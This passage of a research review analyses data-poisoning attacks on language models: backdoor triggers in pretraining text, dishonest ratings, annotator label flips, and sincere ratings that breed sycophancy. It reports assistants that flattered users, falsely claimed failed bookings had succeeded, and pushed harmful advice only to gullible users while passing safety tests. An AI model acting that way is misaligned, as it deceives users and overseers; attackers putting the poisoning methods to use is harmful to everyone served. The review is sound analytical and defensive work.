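The success of an attack also depends on how the poisoned text is written and which trigger it uses. Hu and colleagues compared mock conversations that acted out the malicious behaviour with ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the rule as a fact. They also tried a second trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in a user's own request. With this trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, attacks on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the poisoned text was prose and 3.2% when it was mock conversations. Prose that used the rare string as its trigger succeeded on 10.5% at the same rate.

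The two main studies are therefore compatible. Each behaviour may need a roughly fixed number of documents, and that number may be much larger for a precise command that must survive clean training than for gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not test this properly, which would take several runs at each of several doses and training-set sizes. Souly and colleagues measured most of their backdoors before any safety training and left open whether harder behaviours need more data. The figure of 250 documents is good evidence about gibberish, but it should not be used as a general estimate of how many documents it takes to change a model.

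### A backdoor or a shift for everyone

A successful backdoor leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish their gibberish models from clean ones when the trigger was absent. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned and clean models scored within one percentage point of each other on general tests after pretraining. Most users would never notice a backdoor triggered by a rare string, because they would never type the string by accident. The attacker is the person most likely to receive the bad answer, unless they put the string somewhere other users' assistants would read it, such as a web page.

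The company-name trigger comes closer to affecting ordinary users. After fine-tuning, it worked almost equally well on file paths from the poisoned documents (92.2%) and on paths the model had never seen (92.0%). The model had learned to react to a class of requests, so people who worked with such paths would receive the malicious command without anyone adding a trigger.

Some experiments use no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also planted dialogues in which an assistant favoured one product over another or gave a false answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the bias survived later training and appeared in answers to new questions about the same comparisons, so it could reach anyone who asked about them.

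Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this kind of shift at several poisoning rates. They planted text that favoured one brand over a rival, for example Citroen over Renault, and then checked which of two matching sentences the model gave a higher probability. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's brand 52.5% of the time. The figure rose to 63.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 71.2% at 0.01% and 71.5% at 0.1%. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, leaving increases of about two to three percentage points over a clean model given the same fine-tuning. More of the effect remained in smaller models.

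In these results too, the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter. Larger models trained on more text, so the same poisoning rate gave them more poisoned tokens. At a rate of 0.001%, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 3.0 points, while the largest trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. At ten times that rate, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift better than the rate does, although model size also varied. An effect of number is plausible for a narrow comparison like this one, because few unpoisoned documents rank the two brands.

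A general decline in quality is different, because all the honest text bears on it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known fraction of the training text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They found that

damage ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a

where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. In a simple theory, where the model's best weights change smoothly with the amount of poison, a equals 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues trace this to rare but informative examples in the data. They used larger poisoning rates than studies of backdoors do, because they wanted to observe overall damage. The dilution argument holds up best here: the damage depends on the share of bad text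 and shrinks as that share falls. Prediction quality is only a rough guide to harmful answers, however, and random corruption is not a deliberate attack.

A particular belief may change less gradually. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examined models that continued their pretraining on false statements. The models' preference for the correct answer often held steady for a long time and then flipped quickly, whether the share of poisoned text was small or large. Their preferences shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, which is surprising if frequent repetition in honest text protects a fact. An operator that tests a model only occasionally could miss the start of such a change.

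The evidence is therefore strong for simple backdoors, moderate for biases on a narrow topic, and weak for a small group making an assistant more harmful on every subject. The experiments on bias used small models and mostly harmless comparisons. Adding honest data can also turn a general shift into a backdoor. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, it gave harmful answers to all kinds of questions, which a later section examines. When they added a trigger and ordinary instruction data, the harmful answers appeared only with the trigger, so an operator could wrongly conclude that the ordinary data had fixed the model.

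### From planted documents to users

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled all of each poisoned example. A person who plants a web page has the same control, but a user writes only the prompts, and the model writes the replies. Fendley and colleagues describe a related restriction in clean-label attacks, where every example the attacker alters must still have an answer that a human would judge correct. Unlike in a clean-label attack, the reply in a user's example may be wrong or harmful, but the user must first get the model to write it.

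The harmful answers that Souly and colleagues used for fine-tuning came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a model can learn a backdoor from text that another model wrote after being jailbroken. Users can supply the same kind of material if an operator trains on conversations without removing successful jailbreaks. The operator would have to train the model to imitate those replies, rather than use the conversations for testing or as prompts for new answers. The users would also have to obtain enough of them. One person could obtain fifty to ninety examples, but that number comes from experiments in which every poisoned example trained the model to do exactly the same thing.

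The result with the German number lists applies less well to normal chat logs. Clarke and colleagues removed the instruction to answer in German before training, so the model could not learn to associate the lists with that instruction. A normal chat log includes the user's instruction alongside the reply, so a model trained on it may simply learn to follow such instructions, which is what the operator wants.

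The risk also depends on whether the operator trains the model to predict users' messages as well as the assistant's replies. If so, users can plant text directly, and the success of plain prose in the agent experiment suggests that they would not need the assistant to say anything harmful. If the operator trains it to predict only the replies, a false statement in a prompt serves as context, but the model does not learn to reproduce it.

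Text from outsiders must also survive selection. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a public web page would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one openly documented training set. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 documents into the training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. No comparable estimate exists for a commercial chatbot. In the user-simulator study described earlier, about 8% of conversations remained after selection. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,200 conversations for 250 to survive, provided they were all different and passed as often as ordinary ones. A filter designed to catch attacks would raise the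 number. *LLM Hypnosis* showed that users who can rate replies have another option.

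## Dishonest ratings

A thumbs-up adds one vote to the training data and no text. *LLM Hypnosis* uses dishonest ratings to test two common reasons for considering such votes harmless to collect from strangers. The first is the dilution argument, applied to a single user's votes. The second is that preference tuning changes an assistant's tone and caution but not the facts it states. The paper presents evidence against both, and its evidence against the second is stronger.

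### How a rating teaches content

KTO, the method that trains a model on ratings of single answers, gives every rated answer a loss, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible. In the form that *LLM Hypnosis* uses, the loss is

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began, and z measures how far the model's answers overall have moved. The constant β sets how much a given change counts, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

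Before training, r and z are both 0, so every rated answer has a loss of 0.5. Suppose a user asks about mixing bleach and vinegar and gives a thumbs-up to "yes, it cleans better". With β at 0.1, as in the paper's experiments, making that answer ten times as likely lowers its loss to about 0.44 if z stays near 0. Making a downvoted answer a tenth as likely lowers its loss by the same amount.

The formula doesn't separate how an answer sounds from what it claims. Training can make the whole answer more likely only by making its tokens more likely, including the "yes". To find out how much content a model could learn from ratings, the researchers first wrote the poisoned examples themselves. They planted a false claim in 200 of 2,000 training examples and marked it as a good answer. The model then chose the claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones.

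An ordinary user can choose which of the model's answers to reward, but can't write them. Suppose the model gives one of two answers to a prompt, the bad one with probability p, and the user gives a thumbs-up only when the bad one appears. Early in training, each reply then pushes the model towards the bad answer by an average amount proportional to p × (1 − p). The push is small when p is close to 0, because the user rarely sees the bad answer, and when p is close to 1, because the bad answer can hardly become more likely. The product is about 0.01 if the bad answer appears once in a hundred replies and 0.25 if it appears half the time, so each reply has about 25 times the effect in the second case.

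The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* uses this principle. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the true answer and the planted one about equally likely, so there is no need to wait for the model to make a rare mistake. The prompt also resembles the question other users will ask, so that what the model learns carries over to its answers to them. Such prompts produced the planted answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B-beta. The researchers prompted GPT-5 but did not train it.

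### What a few hundred ratings changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. The researchers tried to plant claims about a fictional animal, false financial headlines, and code that turns off a security check when it connects to a website. In a two-option test, the model chose between a planted answer and a sound one. In an open-ended test, it wrote its own answer, and GPT-4o judged whether that answer contained the planted content.

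| Planted content | Method | Poisoned examples | Planted option chosen in two-option test | Planted content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, from 5% before | The model gave its usual answers |
| False headlines | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, from 34% before | The model gave its usual answers |
| False headlines | KTO | 100 added to 10,000 clean | 73%, from 34% before | – |
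| False facts | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Fictional animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The higher figure for the fictional animal, 65%, comes from prompts that also contained the question the attacker was targeting. The model's general ability hardly changed. It scored about 60% on a short test of general knowledge, down from 63% before training, so an operator who checked only such scores would probably miss the attack.

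The two-option results are weaker than they look. A model that guesses will choose the planted option half the time, so a rise from 5% to 51% could mean the model had become unsure of the correct answer without learning the false one. The figures of 65%, 73% and 80.7% are harder to explain this way. However, the unpoisoned model already chose the false headlines 34% of the time, so the attack had no firm knowledge to overcome.

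People mostly ask an assistant open questions, and false facts rarely appeared in the answers to these. The model kept giving its usual answers after training on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned, even when that meant 2,000 poisoned examples. Planted facts appeared in 16% of answers only when half of a set of 10,000 was poisoned, in what the paper calls a preliminary experiment. No small group could expect to supply half of an operator's ratings across all subjects.

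Insecure code was the exception, as only 200 poisoned examples affected 60% of open-ended answers. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than introducing a new idea that conflicts with what it has learned. This is plausible, since code with the security check turned off is common on the web. But the paper's sample training prompt and sample test task concern the same cryptocurrency exchange, so the result doesn't show that the habit would spread to code in general.

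The effects were small with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The paper reports 11%, but it is unclear whether this is the rate at which the model chose the planted claim or the increase over the original model. Either way, it is far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced from the same poisoned data. The paper calls the two methods' effects comparable, but these numbers don't support that.

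The false headlines provide the best evidence on how the number of poisoned ratings affects an attack. When the researchers went from 200 poisoned examples in 2,000 to 100 among 10,000 clean ones, the poisoned share fell from 10% to about 1%, but the success rate fell only from 80.7% to 73%. They attribute this to clean ratings on other subjects doing little to cancel a consistent push on one subject, which is also why the dilution argument failed for planted documents. But a public collection of general preference data presumably contains few ratings of answers about the same headlines. On a real service, other people would ask about the stock market and some would reward correct answers, and the experiment didn't measure how much those ratings would help.

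### What one user could do

*LLM Hypnosis* says in its abstract that "a single unprivileged user" can cause lasting changes to a model for everyone. One person can certainly submit enough ratings. If half of the replies contain the planted answer, upvoting it 200 times requires about 400 replies, which takes less than three and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

However, the single user in the experiments was simulated. A script built the poisoned training set from prompts and prepared answers and assigned the ratings. Nobody rated answers in a live product. The phrase "single user" accurately describes the access and effort the attack requires, but it doesn't mean that one person has changed an assistant in this way.

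A real user's ratings would also have to make up enough of the training signal. In the earlier example of a million-user service, ordinary people left about 9,990 ratings a week. One person who added 100 would supply about 1% of that week's ratings, the same proportion as in the test with 10,000 clean examples. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, the proportion would be far smaller than any the experiments tested. The attack might still work if the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their proportion, but that would need testing.

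Other obstacles depend on how the operator handles the data. The operator can easily remove hundreds of similar prompts from one account as duplicates, and may keep only a sample of each user's ratings or discard conversations in which the prompt dictated the answer. It may also combine ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI does, whereas *LLM Hypnosis* trained the assistant directly on the poisoned ratings.

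One skilled person could probably produce enough dishonest ratings to bias a small model on a narrow matter, if the operator trained on those ratings with few checks. For a large assistant, a more realistic attacker is a person or small group controlling many accounts. Even then, there is much stronger evidence that the attacker could make the assistant more likely to write insecure code than that they could make it state a false fact in ordinary conversation.

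### Why a reward model is easier to corrupt than the assistant

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) measures how dishonest choices affect a reward model and then the assistant trained on its scores. The attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and picks the better of two answers. The attacker adds a secret word to some harmful requests and picks the more harmful answer for those requests, so that the finished assistant will obey any harmful request containing the word.

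The researchers simulated this on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model gave the safer answer a higher score in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered this to 42.5% for requests with the secret word, but it was about 74% for requests without it. The backdoor appeared in the finished assistant's answers only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, roughly ten times as many.

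One reason is that the reward model only has to rank two answers that already exist, so a small error in its scores can reverse the order. The assistant has to write the harmful answer itself, and a small advantage in score makes little difference if that answer was very unlikely to begin with. The penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point makes this precise. A standard result, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, gives the odds of one answer against another at the end of ideal training:

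odds after = odds before × e^(m/c)

Here m is the gap between the two scores, and c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the assistant initially gives the harmful answer once in a thousand replies. If the corrupted reward model scores that answer higher by c, it already ranks the two answers wrongly, but the harmful answer still appears in only 0.27% of replies. The gap has to reach about seven times c before the harmful answer appears in half of them. Rando and Tramèr found that training reward models on more poisoned comparisons widened the gap in favour of harmful answers.

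The attack also depends on the assistant producing harmful answers during reinforcement learning, when the malicious annotator can no longer choose or label anything. If the assistant never writes a harmful reply to a prompt with the secret word, the corrupted reward model has no such reply to reward. Poisoning more of the data helps the attack here as well, because Rando and Tramèr reused the annotators' prompts in this stage, so more of the prompts contained the secret word. They also suspect that training tolerates some bad labels because it already has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

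Poisoning 3% of the data instead of 5% was enough when the backdoor was limited to requests about murder, although it seldom carried over to other harmful subjects. It was also enough when the researchers went through the reinforcement learning data twice. They assumed that nobody checked the labels, and they took answers from an existing dataset instead of the models they were attacking, so neither percentage is a good estimate for a current assistant. The difference between the stages is more useful because it means an operator can have a badly corrupted reward model while the assistant still appears sound.

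Once the backdoor took hold, reinforcement learning spread it to new subjects. Rando and Tramèr also trained models on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, and the backdoor did not spread to new subjects in those models.

Annotators can also make dishonest choices that change everyone's answers without a trigger. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. The researchers swapped which answer was labelled better in 5% of the pairs in a safety dataset. They chose pairs whose answers differed greatly in length but which the reward model scored as similarly safe. The resulting assistant gave a longer answer than one trained on the original labels to 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. When the researchers instead swapped the labels of random pairs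 in which the rejected answer was longer, the assistant gave a longer answer to 57% of prompts.

As a side effect, those random flips raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while the carefully chosen flips raised it only to 9.9%. The comparisons were about safety, so reversing them at random rewarded unsafe answers. A clumsy attacker could therefore do more general harm than a careful one, but would also be easier to notice.

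### Attackers who choose which labels to flip

DPO has no separate reward model to absorb part of the damage. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the secret-word attack with DPO on three open models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same Anthropic comparisons. They trained a clean model, then flipped the labels on the pairs it ranked most confidently. These flips have an unusually large effect because DPO gives extra weight to pairs that contradict the model's ranking.

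GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers flipped 0.5% of the labels and trained Llama 2 on the data for five passes, answers to requests with the secret word scored 3.4 if the flips were chosen and 2.3 if they were random. After only two passes the scores were 2.1 and 2.0, so at 0.5% the attack needs repeated training as well as chosen flips. With 4% of the labels flipped, chosen flips raised the score to about 4.2 after two passes.

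Choosing which labels to poison did not help the attacker in the two-stage process. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness, the reward model did about as badly as with random poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning in two stages protects against targeted poisoning.

Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which labels to flip, they had to flip 25% of them to match the effect of flipping 50% at random, and they call this impractical. As with planted documents, honest data counteract a general shift in behaviour but not a response tied to a secret word. This helps to explain why *LLM Hypnosis* found only weak effects with DPO, as it tested ordinary questions without a trigger and did not select its examples from a dataset as Pathmanathan and colleagues did.

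An ordinary user could not easily carry out the selective attack. The attacker needs the training data and a similar model, and the best pairs to flip differ between models. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. A user who rates answers in a chat product doesn't see other people's comparisons and has only indirect influence over which pairs the product shows them.

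Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out mathematically how few flips an attacker needs under DPO. They studied a simplified model in which each answer has a fixed list of features and training learns only how much weight to give each feature. In this model, flipping a label adds a fixed arrow to the direction in which training pushes the weights, and the arrow is the same whatever the current weights are. The attacker has a target in mind, and the honest data push back against it. The problem is then to find the smallest set of arrows that cancels this resistance:

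flip as few labels as possible, so that v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K = −g

Each v is the arrow from one flipped label, K is the number of flips, and g is the resistance at the target. The number of flips the attacker needs depends on how closely the arrows align. If the resistance is ten times as long as the longest arrow, ten flips may be enough if the arrows all point the same way, but the attacker needs at least a hundred if they are at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning to identify datasets in which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

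Their experiments on real data test the search method, not an assistant. They took comparisons from a public dataset, secretly chose 7 pairs out of 50 or 10 out of 401, and calculated the target that flipping those pairs would produce. Their algorithms then recovered the chosen pairs, and did so exactly in the matched test with 50 pairs. A solution always existed because the researchers had built the problem from one. The results therefore show that an attacker who can see the data can find a small effective set if one exists, but not how often such a set would make a large assistant harmful.

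Other attackers can add comparisons of their own. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted pairs with answers they had written, equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset, and made a model mention a chosen person or thing positively or negatively. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that the number of pairs an attacker must add may grow in proportion to the dataset. For the false headlines in *LLM Hypnosis*, however, 100 poisoned examples worked almost as well among 10,000 clean ones, probably because only honest data on the attacker's target add to the resistance g, and very little of the dataset bears on one false headline.

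Researchers have studied targeted flips more than defences against them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a modified form of DPO as a defence.

### Organised false feedback on live systems

Email providers have dealt with organised dishonest ratings. Their spam filters learn partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, so spammers have a reason to vote for their own messages. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) describes a lawsuit that Microsoft had just filed against a group of alleged spammers. Microsoft claimed that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. These are one party's allegations, but Microsoft could see the accounts and the votes.

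Spammers also used other people's accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers used bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Its method identified 1.1 million accounts that were probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. An operator that trusts only established accounts could still be vulnerable to this attack, because a hijacked account can have a history of years of honest use.

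Gmail has had the same problem. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as not spam, hoping the filter would learn to let such messages through. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, doesn't say how much any of the attempts changed the filter. The article also describes users of the message board 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in app stores. App rankings are not language models, but these users had no obvious financial motive, and the case shows that people will organise false ratings for reasons other than money.

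These cases show that groups will give false feedback on a very large scale when a system learns from it. They are less useful for estimating how well the method would work on an assistant. A spammer writes the message, votes on it and can soon check whether similar messages reach an inbox. Someone who rates an assistant's answers has to get the model to write the bad answer, then wait for a new version without knowing whether the operator used the ratings.

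No operator of a major assistant appears to have published a first-hand account of organised dishonest ratings. The closest account is by Luxeo, a marketing agency that describes trying to change GPT's answers through mass corrections in chat, partly to learn whether companies could influence what GPT says about their products. This is evidence of an attempt, but an outsider can't tell whether a later change in GPT's answers came from those corrections or from other training data. The lack of published cases isn't good evidence that attacks are rare, because a hundred ratings aimed at one narrow claim would be easy to miss and operators have little reason to publicise the attacks they find.

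## Sincere ratings that reward harmful answers

An assistant can become more harmful through ratings even when nobody is attacking it. Many people like agreement and encouragement, and some like to hear that a bad plan is a good one. If they rate such answers highly and the operator trains on their ratings, the assistant will give more of them. Operators have reported this in real products, though with milder effects than researchers have produced in simulations.

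### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Anyone using Meta AI can add a heart to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. Thumbs-up votes predicted this less well. The researchers then raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in a set of a million examples and used it to train a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart.

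The model predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the actual change in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely leave a heart after one. It might well score a cheerful wrong answer to the bleach question higher than a warning.

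To find out what training on this score would do, the researchers made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, but the weight of the heart score was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
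|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took hearts from 0.1% to about 0.128% of replies, or 28 more per 100,000. Far more replies changed in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

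At the higher weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16% and there were about 13 more safety violations per 1,000 test prompts, though the paper describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. This is only suggestive evidence that hearts made the chatbot less safe, because the paper gives no margin of error for the violations and tripling the heart weight did not raise them further.

The goodbyes are a clearer case of training gone wrong. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, because people often leave one to end a conversation warmly. Training therefore rewarded saying goodbye. At the higher weight, the chatbot began saying things like "Bye! Sending Love!" before the user had finished, and it said goodbye turn after turn to someone who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions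 as the baseline. Every heart behind this change may have been sincere, since users had liked how those conversations ended but had not wanted others to end sooner. The next section covers a verbal habit that ChatGPT later acquired, the subject of OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

The low scores for refusals are more directly a safety problem. Han and colleagues tried to use a small safety classifier to filter out the data that caused them, but this barely helped. They decided to keep adversarial examples in the data and rely on the separate safety reward to correct for them. The advantage is that a safety reward can penalize a harmful answer no matter who liked it or why. However, the safety reward scored only replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, while the heart score applied to prompts from ordinary traffic. A harmful reply to an innocent-looking question, such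 as a request for a stronger bathroom cleaner, could therefore get a high heart score without being scored for safety.

Another team at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the main reward comes from trained annotators because data on users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Over-optimization still occurred. The reward model scored one version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users but only 43.7% on internal prompts, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. Training hard on any imperfect score can cause this problem, whether the score comes from users or paid staff.

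### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI noticed the problem with its GPT-4o update only after every ChatGPT user had received it. The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that something was wrong by Sunday, 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

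The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A modest change in weights can be enough to release it. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. If thumbs have a weight of w and the main reward has the remaining 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

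2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Training favours the honest answer when w is below one third and the flattering answer when w is above it. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But the user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was judging the update by much the same standard that the new reward had trained it to meet. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and these users were not malicious. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

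The thumbs reward probably contributed to the problem, but outsiders can't tell how much from OpenAI's account. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that several of them may have caused the problem together.

Sycophancy may not come only from training on ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether models are sycophantic before they are trained on ratings. One study found that they were, but a later test on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the result. The paper also cites a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. That study found that preference datasets reward this behaviour. Training on ratings may therefore strengthen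 sycophancy that already exists.

### What people reward in real conversations

The thumbs data in *Who's in Charge?* show more directly what users like. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, favourable ratings were above average for each of the three risks the researchers looked for: users forming distorted beliefs, adopting Claude's value judgements, and leaving personal decisions to it. Severe cases are rare; Anthropic estimates that they occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

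The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. But users who had gone against their own values by acting on Claude's advice or wording, and users who had adopted its value judgements, gave ratings well below average. This is probably because the researchers often identified these last two groups by their expressions of regret. For example, some people had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately felt that it was not really theirs. Honest ratings can correct a harmful answer only if the user notices the harm before rating. Someone who asks about bleach and vinegar and rates the answer before cleaning the bathroom will not yet have noticed any harm.

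The same study tested whether a reward model would pass these preferences on to an assistant. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the replies that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. Selecting more strongly did not raise or lower the share of disempowering replies by much. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why the share did not rise much.

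Implicit signals may have the same weakness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied chat logs from participants, many of whom used chatbots heavily. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was otherwise. Conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who already wanted a long conversation may have steered it towards romance. But an operator that counts continued chatting as approval would reward such messages whether or not they prolonged the conversation.

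### Training that finds the gameable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a model can learn to give harmful answers only to the people who like them. Even if only a few people reward such answers, everyone else's ratings may therefore not outweigh theirs.

A language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, treated the top sixteenth by rating as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the assistant on them with KTO. They then repeated the process with the updated assistant. The assistant began as the same safety-trained Llama model, and user feedback was its only reward.

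At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could game. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist to approve of things like drug use, theft or violence, and rewarded it for doing so. In another, the assistant tried to book a flight or hotel with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. Other settings covered political opinions and advice on whether to try something risky. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting. The therapist encouraged relapses, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

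The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The assistant could see notes describing these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant encouraged them in harmful behaviour and gave the rest appropriate advice.

The 2% figure understates these users' influence on training. The algorithm Williams and colleagues describe ranks all the conversations in a round together and keeps the top sixteenth, or 6.25%, as thumbs-up examples. If every conversation with a gameable user ended up there, 2% of conversations would supply 32% of the thumbs-up examples. The earlier formula for the signal share does not account for this selection.

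The notes matter even more. Let g be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the assistant can see. Suppose a gameable user rates a harmful answer G points higher than a careful one, and any other user rates it L points lower. On average, the harmful answer earns a better rating when

g × G > (1 − g) × L, which means g > L / (G + L)

If both gaps are 5 points, the harmful answer has the higher expected rating once g exceeds 50%. With no information about the user, g is 2% and the careful answer's expected rating is much higher. But if the notes contain a phrase that is 49 times as common among gameable users as among others, g reaches 50%, and any stronger clue gives the harmful answer the higher expected rating for that user. As with a backdoor, honest ratings from people without the clue don't prevent this.

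The clue that identifies gameable users can be arbitrary. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues made the gameable users fond of red (one had a lucky red armband) and the others fond of blue. The assistant learned to treat the two groups differently faster than it had when the notes called people gullible. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only from what they wrote next. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with others. When the assistant targets users inaccurately, some of the harm falls on people whose ratings never encouraged it.

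### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy assistant, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But the assistant scored better on standard safety tests, so an operator could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The filter often reduced harm, but none of its variants worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant learned to be harmful from the remaining borderline ones. This may be because training repeatedly rewarded the more indulgent of two acceptable answers, until the model became more indulgent than any example it had learned from.

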